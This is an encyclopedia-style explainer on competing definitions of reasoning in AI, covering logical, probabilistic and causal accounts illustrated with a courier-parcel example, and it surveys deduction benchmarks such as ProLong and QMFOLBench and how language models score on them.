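# What counts as reasoning in an AI system: competing definitions and the tests that follow from them

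## What a definition of reasoning has to decide

Reasoning, in the broadest sense, is reaching a conclusion from information that supports it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines that do this since the 1950s, and they have used the word for several things. Some mean proof in formal logic. Others mean calculating with probabilities, recombining skills and facts that a system already has, or, most recently, the text that a chatbot writes before it gives its answer. Some philosophers reserve the word for drawing a conclusion because one sees that the premises support it. A system can reason in one of these senses and not in another, so whether AI reasons depends on which sense is meant.

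### One parcel and three programs

Suppose a courier firm has a rule that every parcel over 10 kg is insured, and Ana's parcel weighs 12 kg. Three programs receive the rule, the weight and the question "Is Ana's parcel insured?", and all three print "insured".

The lookup program holds a table of old questions and their answers, which includes this question. The rule program reads the rule and the weight, checks that 12 is more than 10, and prints the answer the rule gives. The shortcut program was trained on thousands of old questions, where the answer was usually "yes" when the numbers were large. Twelve counts as large, so it prints "insured".

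Now Ben arrives with a 14 kg parcel. The lookup program has no answer because its table has no row for Ben, but the other two programs still get the answer right. Then the firm changes its rule so that every parcel *under* 10 kg is insured. The new rule doesn't cover Ana's 12 kg parcel, so the rule program prints "does not follow", but the shortcut program still prints "insured". The shortcut program also gets a 3 kg parcel wrong because 3 is a small number, even though the new rule covers that parcel.

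A definition of reasoning can depend on the result, meaning whether the answers are right. By that standard the three programs are equal on Ana's parcel, and only a question that they answer differently can separate them. Testing a thousand more heavy parcels under the old rule would never expose the shortcut program. A definition can also depend on the process, meaning how the program arrived at its answer, and then the rule program differs from the other two even on the first question. Or it can depend on the guarantee that the process gives. If the rule and the weight are correct, the rule program's answer cannot be false.

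Process and guarantee do not always occur together. Suppose a program knows the original rule, learns that Carla's parcel is insured, and concludes that it weighs more than 10 kg. The program applies a rule in an orderly way, but its conclusion is not guaranteed, since Carla may have insured a 2 kg parcel. A guarantee can also come from outside the program. If the shortcut program is paired with a checker that blocks every answer that does not follow from the rule, the pair will never release a bad inference, although the answers still start as guesses. Some of the AI systems that now prove new theorems are built similarly. One example, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), is AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that relies on Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

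Even the strongest guarantee about inference can't ensure that a conclusion is true. If the courier's scales are faulty and Ana's parcel really weighs 9 kg, the rule program prints a false conclusion even though its inference is sound. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) argue in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* that drawing only sound inferences ensures only "that inference is not the source of that error". Every description of the natural world leaves something out, they argue, so anything that reasons about the world for long enough will reach false conclusions. They therefore treat the choice between a method with a guarantee and one without it as a practical decision that weighs one more source of error against gains such as speed.

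Researchers divide along much the same lines. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI emphasizes results, telling Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", because a right answer reached by a flawed process gives little basis for trusting the next one. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google comes close to asking for a guarantee, since he wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

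### The terms

The rule and the weight of Ana's parcel are premises, the statements an argument starts from. "Ana's parcel is insured" is the conclusion. Inference is moving from the premises to the conclusion, though in machine learning the word also means running a trained model on an input.

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), a survey of the early work, describes three main kinds of inference. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, as with Ana's parcel. In induction, observations make a conclusion likely. A clerk who has seen forty heavy parcels, all of them insured, expects the next heavy one to be insured too. Abduction infers the best explanation. The clerk sees an insurance sticker on a parcel and supposes that the parcel is heavy, which would explain the sticker, though other things could too.

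Deduction has the most exact definition. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of adaptive reasoning in language models, writes x for the input, r₁, r₂ and so on for the intermediate steps, and y for the answer. A process is deductive if

x ∪ {r₁, …, rₖ₋₁} ⊨ rₖ for every step k, and x ∪ r ⊨ y.

The sign ⊨ stands for entailment, meaning that whatever is on its right is true in every case where everything on its left is true. Each step must follow from the input and the earlier steps, and the answer must follow from the input and all the steps. The formula covers guarantee thoroughly but hardly covers process, since a program that fetched "insured" from a table and then printed a valid derivation above it would satisfy every line.

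There is less agreement about induction. Huang and Chang give the example of concluding that the next winged creature will probably be a bird because all those seen so far were birds. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* defines induction as inferring a general hypothesis from examples, with a measure of how complex each candidate hypothesis is. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery, follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in defining induction as *testing* a hypothesis that abduction has already supplied. A system that generalises well from examples but never checks its generalisations would meet the definition in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* but not Peirce's.

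A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It writes an answer by predicting one token at a time and adding each to the text. The training distribution is the mix of examples used in training. The shortcut program was trained on questions in which large numbers went with "yes". The question about Ben's parcel resembles thoseRelated examples, but the question with the changed rule doesn't.

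Whether a question tests reasoning depends partly on how many similar questions the model has already seen. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment, for which they report no measurements. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain style may have to work through several steps to solve the fourth. After ten thousand such problems, it may be able to solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. This implies that test writers cannot tell from a question's wording alone whether it requires a given model to reason.

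A chain of thought is the text that a language model produces between the question and its final answer. For Ana's parcel, it might be "The rule covers parcels over 10 kg. 12 is more than 10, so the parcel is insured." In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that models often do better on arithmetic and common-sense questions if the prompt includes a few worked examples with steps like these. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought without such examples, usually by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards answers a computer can check. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. The name "reasoning model" refers to how a model was trained and what its output looks like, so whether such a model reasons is a separate question.

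### Many definitions, none agreed

Huang and Chang define reasoning twice. In their introduction, it is a cognitive process of "using evidence, arguments, and logic to arrive at conclusions or make judgments". A page later, it is "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion or a decision. Neither definition helps much in classifying the parcel programs. The shortcut program draws on past experience and reaches a conclusion, and looking things up in a table is systematic. Whether the program reasons therefore depends on what "logical" means, which neither definition explains.

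*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2023) says that reasoning has no clear definition for language models, and that papers often use the word to mean informal reasoning without always saying so. The survey itself focuses on "informal deductive reasoning". The two terms fit together awkwardly, because the survey describes informal reasoning as based on intuition and possibly unreliable, and deduction as certain to preserve truth. The phrase most likely means an argument of deductive form in everyday language, with nothing to check the steps. In the slides for a talk on the survey, the one headed "What's Reasoning?" gives another definition and cites ChatGPT as its source.

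Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, quotes both of the survey's definitions and its distinction between formal and informal reasoning, and concludes that what researchers mean by the word "is not clear at all". Højer also traces how the usage spread. GPT-2's developers called it a multi-task learner in 2019, and a year later GPT-3's developers called it a few-shot learner, able to pick up a task from a handful of examples. Papers from 2022 onwards switched to "reasoning" and "reasoners" because models wrote out steps. In Højer's account, the word had come to describe the format of the output but kept its dictionary sense of thinking logically and systematically. Højer holds that language models do not reason in that sense and prefers the term "inference".

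Abelson reported in *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other* (1975) that AI researchers already had two traditions, each with its own term. "Reasoning" meant working formally on abstract propositions with logical or mathematical rules. "Inferencing" meant working informally on concrete facts with common sense, in which a program matched its input to large structures in memory and used them to work out what to expect. Abelson thought an intelligent system would probably need both.

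Half a century later, surveys disagree about whether the informal kind counts as reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts intuitive judgments driven by biases and heuristics as informal reasoning, so by its wording the shortcut program reasons, though badly. Nwadike and colleagues set a much higher bar. They distinguish memorization, the near-exact replay of text seen before, from what they call comprehension, in which learned associations are enough to pick the answer. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", and the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer it without any intermediate step. The lookup program fits well under memorization, and the shortcut program under comprehension.

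Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The rule program makes one comparison and halts, always in the same way, so by this definition it probably does not reason either, though its inference is a textbook deduction. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines reasoning more loosely, as a sequence in which some function produces each step from the question, the background knowledge and the steps before it. In that general form, the definition does not require the function to be a good one.

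Definitions split in a similar way over abduction. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* counts a language model as performing abduction when it generates a plausible explanation of some observations. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) says such output only appears abductive, and places the models "between" older statistical processes and human abduction. Both accounts can accept the same output as a good explanation, but they differ on whether producing one is enough to count as abduction.

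Sorting the literature has not produced a common definition. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, grouped more than 300 papers under nine headings. Some headings name a subject (mathematics, common sense), and others name a format (chain of thought), an aid (retrieval of documents, use of tools) or a training method (reinforcement learning). They conclude that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviours rather than a single ability, and that researchers often assess it operationally, by what a model manages to do. This is a fair description of current practice, but it doesn't explain what makes all these behaviours reasoning.

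Davis and colleagues offered an explanation for this sort of disagreement long before language models. They wrote that AI was a young field and had taken its ideas of intelligent reasoning from five older fields.

| Parent field | What intelligent reasoning is | AI work that descends from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical logic | Formal calculation, typically deduction | Logic-based systems, the programming language Prolog |
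| Psychology | A characteristic human behaviour | Systems that capture expert knowledge, general models of problem solving |
| Biology | Responses that emerge from many simple connected processors | Neural networks |
| Statistics | Obeying the axioms of probability theory | Causal networks |
| Economics | Obeying utility theory, which adds values and preferences to probability | Rational agents |

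Each field that AI research on reasoning grew out of has its own idea of success. If an experienced clerk glances at a big box and calls it insured, a logician would say the clerk has skipped the argument, while a psychologist would count the glance as part of what a theory of reasoning has to explain. Logicians look for a short, exact account, while psychologists allow that intelligence may be a large, untidy collection of mechanisms with no concise description. Davis and colleagues add that researchers rarely state these differences, so they argue about technical choices when they actually disagree about what reasoning is. The same thing happens today when one side cites the problems a model has solved, the other cites flaws in its chain of thought, and each thinks the other has missed the point.

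### Naming a program after a hope

An early warning about labels came from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery in April 1976. Among other things, McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", which Paine (2009), in a blog post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains as naming parts of a program after what the programmer would like them to do. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, especially the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements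 some part of understanding.

Mitchell extends the warning to tests. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the measured human scores on benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and headlines announced that machines understood language better than people. Yet many such benchmarks contained statistical shortcuts, features that correlate with the right answer but don't make it right, and a program could score highly by relying on them.

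Even careful authors sometimes make the same mistake with the word "reasoning". In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out that Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", yet dropped the inner quotation marks in their title, which says that chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues argue that when a word has both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one, its users can benefit from the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one when challenged. They do not claim that anyone intends this, but the effect is foreseeable either way. Nwadike and colleagues set a demanding standard for reasoning, but they too call associations between tokens "comprehension", which is nearly the label McDermott objected to.

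McDermott's remedy works on the parcel programs too. Naming all three REASON wouldn't establish that any of them reasons. If they are called G0034, G0035 and G0036 instead, anyone who says one of them reasons has to specify which inputs it handles, what it does with them, and what would make it fail.

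## Reasoning as logical inference

The oldest definition of reasoning in AI comes from formal logic. On this definition, a system reasons if it derives conclusions from explicitly stated premises by rules that are valid because of their form. With such rules, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, whatever the premises are about. For example, "Every parcel over 10 kg is insured, and Ana's parcel is over 10 kg, so Ana's parcel is insured" has the same form as "Every whale is a mammal, and Moby Dick is a whale, so Moby Dick is a mammal", so if one is valid, the other is too. The definition is still in use. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes formal reasoning as the explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols.

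### The first logic programs

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955. The program proved theorems in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". The National Academies Press memoir *Allen Newell* describes it as the program usually thought of as the birth of AI.

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) defines a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a statement that follows from earlier ones in the sequence by the rules of logic. One rule is substitution, which lets the paper's program replace a variable with any statement, as long as it replaces every occurrence. For example, replacing p with "p or q" turns "(p or p) implies p" into "([p or q] or [p or q]) implies (p or q)".

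The three researchers gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. It could use each theorem it proved in later proofs, which made a large difference. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed, and with the axioms and one helpful theorem it needed three steps and fifteen minutes.

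The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. It could fail to find a proof that existed, and it stopped searching after some time. Newell and colleagues had also devised an algorithm that searched every possibility, but they estimated that it would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

John McCarthy wanted to extend this approach from mathematics to everyday life. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language. People would improve it by telling it things, without needing to know how it worked inside. McCarthy's test for common sense was whether a program automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

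In McCarthy's main example, someone sits at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The premises include that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk within the home and drive within the county. General rules connect places with ways of travelling and actions with their results. From all this, the program was meant to deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)), an instruction to walk to the car.

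### First-order logic

Propositional logic cannot express what "every parcel" and "Ana's parcel" have in common. First-order logic can, because it describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. A constant names one object, so *a* can name Ana's parcel. A predicate expresses a property or a relation, so Heavy(a) can mean that Ana's parcel weighs more than 10 kg. A variable such as x can stand for any object, and a quantifier says whether a statement holds for every object (∀) or for at least one (∃). With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the courier's rule becomes

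∀x (Parcel(x) ∧ Heavy(x) → Insured(x)).

The two facts are Parcel(a) and Heavy(a), assuming that something has already compared 12 with 10.

These premises entail Insured(a), meaning that Insured(a) is true in every possible case where the premises are true. A program can't check every case, because there are infinitely many. But it can write a derivation, which is a finite list of steps that each follow a fixed rule.

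A proof method is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. Either property is easy to get alone, because a method that never derives anything is sound and one that derives every sentence is complete. The Logic Theorist's rules were sound, but its search was incomplete.

### Proving that Ana's parcel is insured

Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to see at once that it was correct. Robinson (1965), in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*, argued that a computer doesn't need such small steps. A rule of inference only has to be sound and "effective", meaning that an algorithm can decide whether a step applies the rule correctly. Proof checkers such as Lean also depend on rules being effective in this sense.

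Robinson's rule, resolution, works by contradiction. To prove that Ana's parcel is insured, the program first negates the goal, which gives ¬Insured(a), where ¬ means "not". It then converts everything to clauses, which are lists of simple statements joined by "or" (∨). "If A and B, then C" becomes "not A, or not B, or C":

1. ¬Parcel(x) ∨ ¬Heavy(x) ∨ Insured(x)
2. Parcel(a)
3. Heavy(a)
4. ¬Insured(a)

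Clause 1 contains Insured(x) and clause 4 contains ¬Insured(a). They become exact opposites if x is replaced by a. Finding a replacement that makes two expressions match is called unification, which MathWorld describes as a key technique in resolution proofs. The program can now cancel the two opposites and join whatever is left of the two clauses. Repeating this gives three new clauses:

5. ¬Parcel(a) ∨ ¬Heavy(a), from 1 and 4
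6. ¬Heavy(a), from 5 and 2
7. □, from 6 and 3

The sign □ stands for the empty clause. An "or" statement is true only if at least one of its parts is true, and the empty clause has no parts, so it can't be true. Clauses 1 to 4 therefore can't all be true. If the rule and the two facts are true, the negated goal must be false, so Ana's parcel is insured.

Cancelling opposites is safe because they can't both be true. If Insured(a) is false, something else in clause 1 has to be true. Robinson proved that resolution is also complete in the sense that a finite set of clauses is contradictory if and only if repeated resolution eventually produces the empty clause.

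With the changed rule, every parcel *under* 10 kg is insured. Let Light(x) mean that x weighs less than 10 kg. Resolution derives ¬Light(a) and then stops, because no clause cancels it. The program can report that the conclusion does not follow, but it hasn't shown that Ana's parcel is uninsured, since the firm might insure it for some other reason.

Forward chaining works in the other direction, starting from the facts. In each round, the program finds every rule whose conditions are all met and adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. Under the original rule, the first round adds Insured(a). If insured parcels need a signature, and parcels that need a signature go by van, the second round adds NeedsSignature(a) and the third adds ByVan(a). The fourth adds nothing, so the program stops.

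The number of rounds is a measure of difficulty called proof depth. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) defines the depth of a provable conclusion as the round in which it appears, so ByVan(a) has depth 3. For an unprovable conclusion, the depth is the round at which the rules yield no new conclusions.

### What the definition requires

The proof about Ana's parcel doesn't depend on what its predicates mean, so it would still work if "parcel", "insured" and the rest were nonsense words. Brian Cantwell Smith turned this feature of logic into a general claim about reasoning in a 1982 dissertation, quoted in Rapaport's *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (2004). Smith's hypothesis is that anything that reasons intelligently about the world must contain structures "of a roughly linguistic sort" that represent what it knows, and a process that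 works on those structures by their form alone. In a second version, Smith adds that the structures must help to cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

According to notes from the University at Buffalo, the hypothesis gives a necessary condition, and the phrase "roughly linguistic" sets it against connectionism, the approach behind neural networks. The rule program from the courier's office meets the condition because it reads a stated rule and acts on it. The shortcut program probably fails because nothing in it represents the rule. But the lookup program passes, since its table consists of sentences that it matches by their form and that determine what it prints.

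The lookup program lacks variables. Its entry for Ana's parcel doesn't apply to Ben's, whereas a rule about "every parcel" covers any parcel the firm will ever handle. McCarthy made a similar point about the airport example. A machine that stored a separate sentence for each pair of places one can drive between would need n(n − 1)/2 sentences for n places, or 4,950 for a hundred. McCarthy wrote that people clearly don't memorize all of these, so it would be "cheating" to let the machine start with them.

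The logical definition requires explicit premises, variables that can stand for anything, and soundness. A system is sound if every conclusion it derives follows from its premises, whatever the subject matter. The definition doesn't require completeness, the ability to derive every conclusion that follows, because that would exclude the Logic Theorist.

### Where logical inference breaks down

Even a complete method may never give an answer. Suppose the courier adds a rule that every parcel x has a return parcel, written r(x). From Parcel(a), forward chaining derives Parcel(r(a)), then Parcel(r(r(a))), and so on forever. A person can see that this will never show that Ben's parcel is insured, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can recognise every conclusion that doesn't follow. First-order validity is called semi-decidable because a program can still confirm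 every conclusion that does follow.

Finding a proof can be difficult even when one exists. Methods before resolution replaced variables with specific objects and tested the results for contradictions, but the number of combinations grew enormously. Robinson describes an earlier program in which a mathematician chose the combinations, standing in for "a benevolent and omniscient demon" who would know which ones to try. Resolution avoids much of this work because it keeps variables until a match requires a particular object. Robinson still called the simplest procedure based on it quite inefficient, and proposed further principles to guide the search.

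McCarthy thought any intelligence in the advice taker would lie in choosing the premises, not in the routine that drew conclusions from them. This is a difficulty for the logical definition, which specifies the routine exactly but not how to choose the premises.

Logical inference also requires a way to select the premises. After McCarthy presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the program would have to pick out the few relevant facts from countless millions, a task he called vastly harder than anything the Logic Theorist did. He also doubted that "walk to your car" followed from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper and the example ignored the time of the flight. McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless "although its premises cannot be guaranteed", and that the example was deliberately simple.

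McCarthy expected that solving the simple case would make the complicated ones easy, though not everyone agreed. But to make the airport argument sound, someone would have to write down everything that could affect the trip, and first-order logic has no method for extracting such premises from observations or data.

Finally, classical logic has no way to withdraw a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) explains that its consequence relation is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises T implies B, then T together with any further premise A also implies B. Suppose a clerk learns that Ana's parcel contains cash, which the firm never insures. Adding this to the premises doesn't remove the conclusion Insured(a). The program can now derive both Insured(a) and ¬Insured(a), and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything.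 The firm could write the exception into its rule, but it would also have to write in every other exception, including those nobody has thought of.

Researchers responded with non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle published three influential papers on them in 1980. One general method is to consider only the preferred cases in which the premises hold, such as the most normal ones. The premises imply B if B is true in all of these cases. A heavy parcel counts as insured by default, but learning about the cash changes which cases are preferred, so the conclusion no longer follows. Doyle had already built a "truth maintenance system" that recorded what each belief depended on, including the absence of other beliefs, and used this record to revise beliefs.

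This repair weakens the guarantee, because a default conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers hoped non-monotonic logic would be a general way to reason about uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s calculating with probabilities was clearly better for many applications.

### Harman's objection

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic isn't a theory of reasoning. In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), he defines reasoning as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, which means dropping some as well as adding others. A logical rule describes which statements follow from which, but does not specify what anyone should believe. Harman developed this view in the book *Change in View* (1986).

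Suppose a clerk believes the courier's rule and that Ana's parcel weighs 12 kg, then finds a form showing that the parcel is uninsured. The rule and the weight imply that it is insured, but the clerk may be wrong to conclude this, because the scales could be faulty or the rule could have changed. Resolution would show that the clerk's beliefs contradict each other, but not which one to give up.

Even when nothing conflicts, a conclusion may not be worth drawing. "Ana's parcel is insured" implies "Ana's parcel is insured or the moon is made of cheese", along with infinitely many similar statements. A mind that stored them all would have no room for anything else, a problem Harman calls clutter. McCarthy had anticipated part of this problem when he warned that the advice taker should never apply its deduction routine to everything it knew at once.

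Harman doubts that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" always applies. Sensible people believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, and this belief cannot be true if all the others are. Someone who finds a contradiction and has no time to resolve it may do best to keep the conflicting beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes two kinds of reply to Harman. Some philosophers say that his idea of logic is too narrow, because newer formal systems do model the revision of beliefs. Others accept the distinction but argue that logic and reasoning are still linked, because reasoning aims at true beliefs and everything a true belief entails is also true, so knowing what follows helps to achieve that aim. The second reply seems right, but it only makes valid inference useful to a reasoner, while the logical definition treats it as the whole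 of reasoning.

The objection also implies that tests of deduction measure only part of reasoning. The system has to work out what follows from fixed premises, so these tests don't measure whether it can decide that a premise is wrong.

### Tests that grade problems by proof depth

A test based on the logical definition states all the premises, asks whether a conclusion follows, and increases the proof depth to see where a system starts to fail. RuleTaker (2020) and ProofWriter (2021) established this format, using an algorithm to generate rules and facts and fixed templates to turn them into English. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares both with later tests and adds a new one, QMFOLBench. The table combines that comparison with ProLong, a test from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026).

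| Test | Source of the logic | Source of the wording | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | Algorithm | Templates | 5 |
| ProofWriter | Algorithm | Templates | 5 |
| FOLIO | People | People | 7 |
| ProverQA | Software tool | Language model | 9 |
| QMFOLBench | Algorithm | Language model | 20 |
| ProLong | Algorithm | None (program code) | 22 |

The depths are only roughly comparable, since the tests define depth differently. ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles that require satisfying several constraints at once, instead measures difficulty by the number of possible arrangements. Accuracy fell sharply on puzzles with more than ten million arrangements.

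Test writers also have to decide which logic to use. ProofWriter has two marking schemes, one that treats an unstated fact as false and another that treats it as unknown. Under the firm's changed rule, "Ana's parcel is insured" would be false in the first scheme and unknown in the second.

A system can also guess the answer from a problem's depth alone if the unprovable problems in a test tend to be shallower than the provable ones. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* balances the two groups by depth to prevent this. BERT, an early language model, did learn to rely on statistical shortcuts when researchers trained it on generated logic problems.

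Many older tests have become too easy to be informative. *HyperLogic* (2026), which introduces a harder test in Chinese, compared three leading models on seven existing reasoning benchmarks written in ordinary language. On five of them, the models scored within three points of each other.

ProLong tests models on long proofs that use simple logic. Its problems are small programs in Prolog, a programming language based on first-order logic, with meaningless names such as p and q so that models can't rely on world knowledge. Each predicate has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules. Each provable question is paired with an unprovable one, made by altering a single fact. At depth 22, the median problem is 62,000 tokens long, and the proof needs every rule and fact in the problem. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second.

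Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, and all scored almost perfectly on shallow problems. Beyond depth 10, most approached 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, stayed accurate up to depth 16 but scored 67% at depth 20. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores are not the current limit.

The researchers conclude that the models have not learned a robust version of backward chaining, the method of working from the question back to the facts. The falling scores alone don't establish this, because a system with the right method could also fail on long proofs. If it made an average of one error per thousand steps, it would complete a thousand steps without error only about 37% of the time, and the longest proofs in ProLong probably have more steps than that. Such a system would still lack the reliability that the logical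 definition requires.

The models' errors provide better evidence. As the proofs got longer, many models increasingly answered "unprovable" regardless of the question. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable questions. It correctly identified 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11% of its explanations for those answers identified the missing fact.

GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable questions at that depth, and named the missing fact in 34 cases. In 21 others, it said a provable fact was missing. The remaining 29 explanations were vague or absent, which is hard to interpret because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's chain of thought. GPT-5.5 also did most of the grading. Still, grading only the answers would have given all 84 full credit.

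Length accounts for part of the decline. In another experiment, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, all around 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0, where the model only has to find a stated fact, to 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99% at depth 0 on the original problems, where a depth-0 program had only about 133 tokens. So the models made errors both in finding the premises and in chaining them together.

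QMFOLBench adds width (the number of "and" and "or" connectives in the rules) and distractors (irrelevant rules that resemble the relevant ones). Zheng and colleagues used a language model to put each problem into English, translated it back into logic, and used a theorem prover to confirm that the answer was unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the eight models they tested. Accuracy fell as depth, width and the number of distractors increased. The models did better when the right answer was "true" than when it was "false" or "unknown". This is the opposite of the bias in ProLong, so neither bias is likely to be a general feature of how language models deduce.

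Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy varied between problems about food, animals, universities and mathematics even when the logical structure was identical. This is more direct evidence than the effect of depth that the models don't reason by logical form alone, because a system that did would treat these as the same problem.

Training on a particular kind of problem can also raise scores. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six large models on generated logic problems with depths from 4 to 32, and all of them got worse as depth increased. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, had been trained with reinforcement learning on problems of the same kind. It still got 40% right at depth 28, and the only large model that did as well was about a hundred times its size. The paper attributes the result to training on that distribution, so a high score at great depth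 may not carry over to other kinds of deduction.

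## Reasoning as probabilistic and causal inference

Few facts about the world are certain, and classical logic can't express that a parcel is *probably* insured. A probabilistic definition of reasoning replaces premises with degrees of belief, numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Under this definition, a system reasons if it uses probabilities it already has to compute the probability that answers a new question.

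### Bayes' rule and an umbrella

The computation needs only two rules. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. The sum rule splits a probability into cases, and the product rule gives the probability that two things are both true:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The product rule works in either order, so P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B). Dividing both by P(B) gives Bayes' rule:

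P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the prior, the belief in A before learning B, and P(A | B) is the posterior, the belief afterwards. P(B | A) is the likelihood, which measures how well A predicts B.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a colleague brings an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Someone in a windowless office sees the colleague arrive with an umbrella. How likely is it that it's raining?

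P(umbrella) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(rain | umbrella) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If the colleague arrives without an umbrella, the same calculation gives 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05.

With many variables, the number of cases becomes unmanageable. A table of every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries. Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) popularised a more compact form, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow into each variable from the variables it directly depends on, which are its parents. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor per variable:

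P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If rain also makes the pavement wet, the network has one arrow from rain to umbrella and another from rain to pavement, and the product is P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain) × P(wet | rain). This assumes that once someone knows whether it is raining, the umbrella gives no further information about the pavement. Such assumptions greatly reduce how many probabilities the network has to store. If no variable has more than three parents, 20 variables need at most 160 numbers.

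### Seeing no umbrella and banning umbrellas

If the office bans umbrellas and the colleague therefore arrives without one, the chance of rain is still 0.3, because the ban doesn't affect the weather. Anyone who applied the earlier figure of 0.05 would wrongly conclude that the ban had made rain much less likely.

Pearl introduced the do-operator to mark this difference. P(rain | no umbrella) is 0.05, but P(rain | do(no umbrella)) is 0.3. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) defines an intervention as an operation on the network that replaces the arrows into one variable, along with that variable's factor, and keeps every other factor. The ban replaces P(umbrella | rain) with a factor that makes "no umbrella" certain whatever the weather, and leaves P(rain) at 0.3.

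This works only if the arrows are right, and observations alone may not determine them. Someone could draw the arrow from umbrella to rain instead, with P(umbrella) = 0.34 and the two posteriors above as the chances of rain. This backwards network gives every combination of rain and umbrella the same probability as the original, so no record of past days could show which is right. Yet it predicts that a ban would cut the chance of rain to 0.05. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves that, for a class of causal models, a limit of this kind applies to every method that learns only from observations, however many it has.

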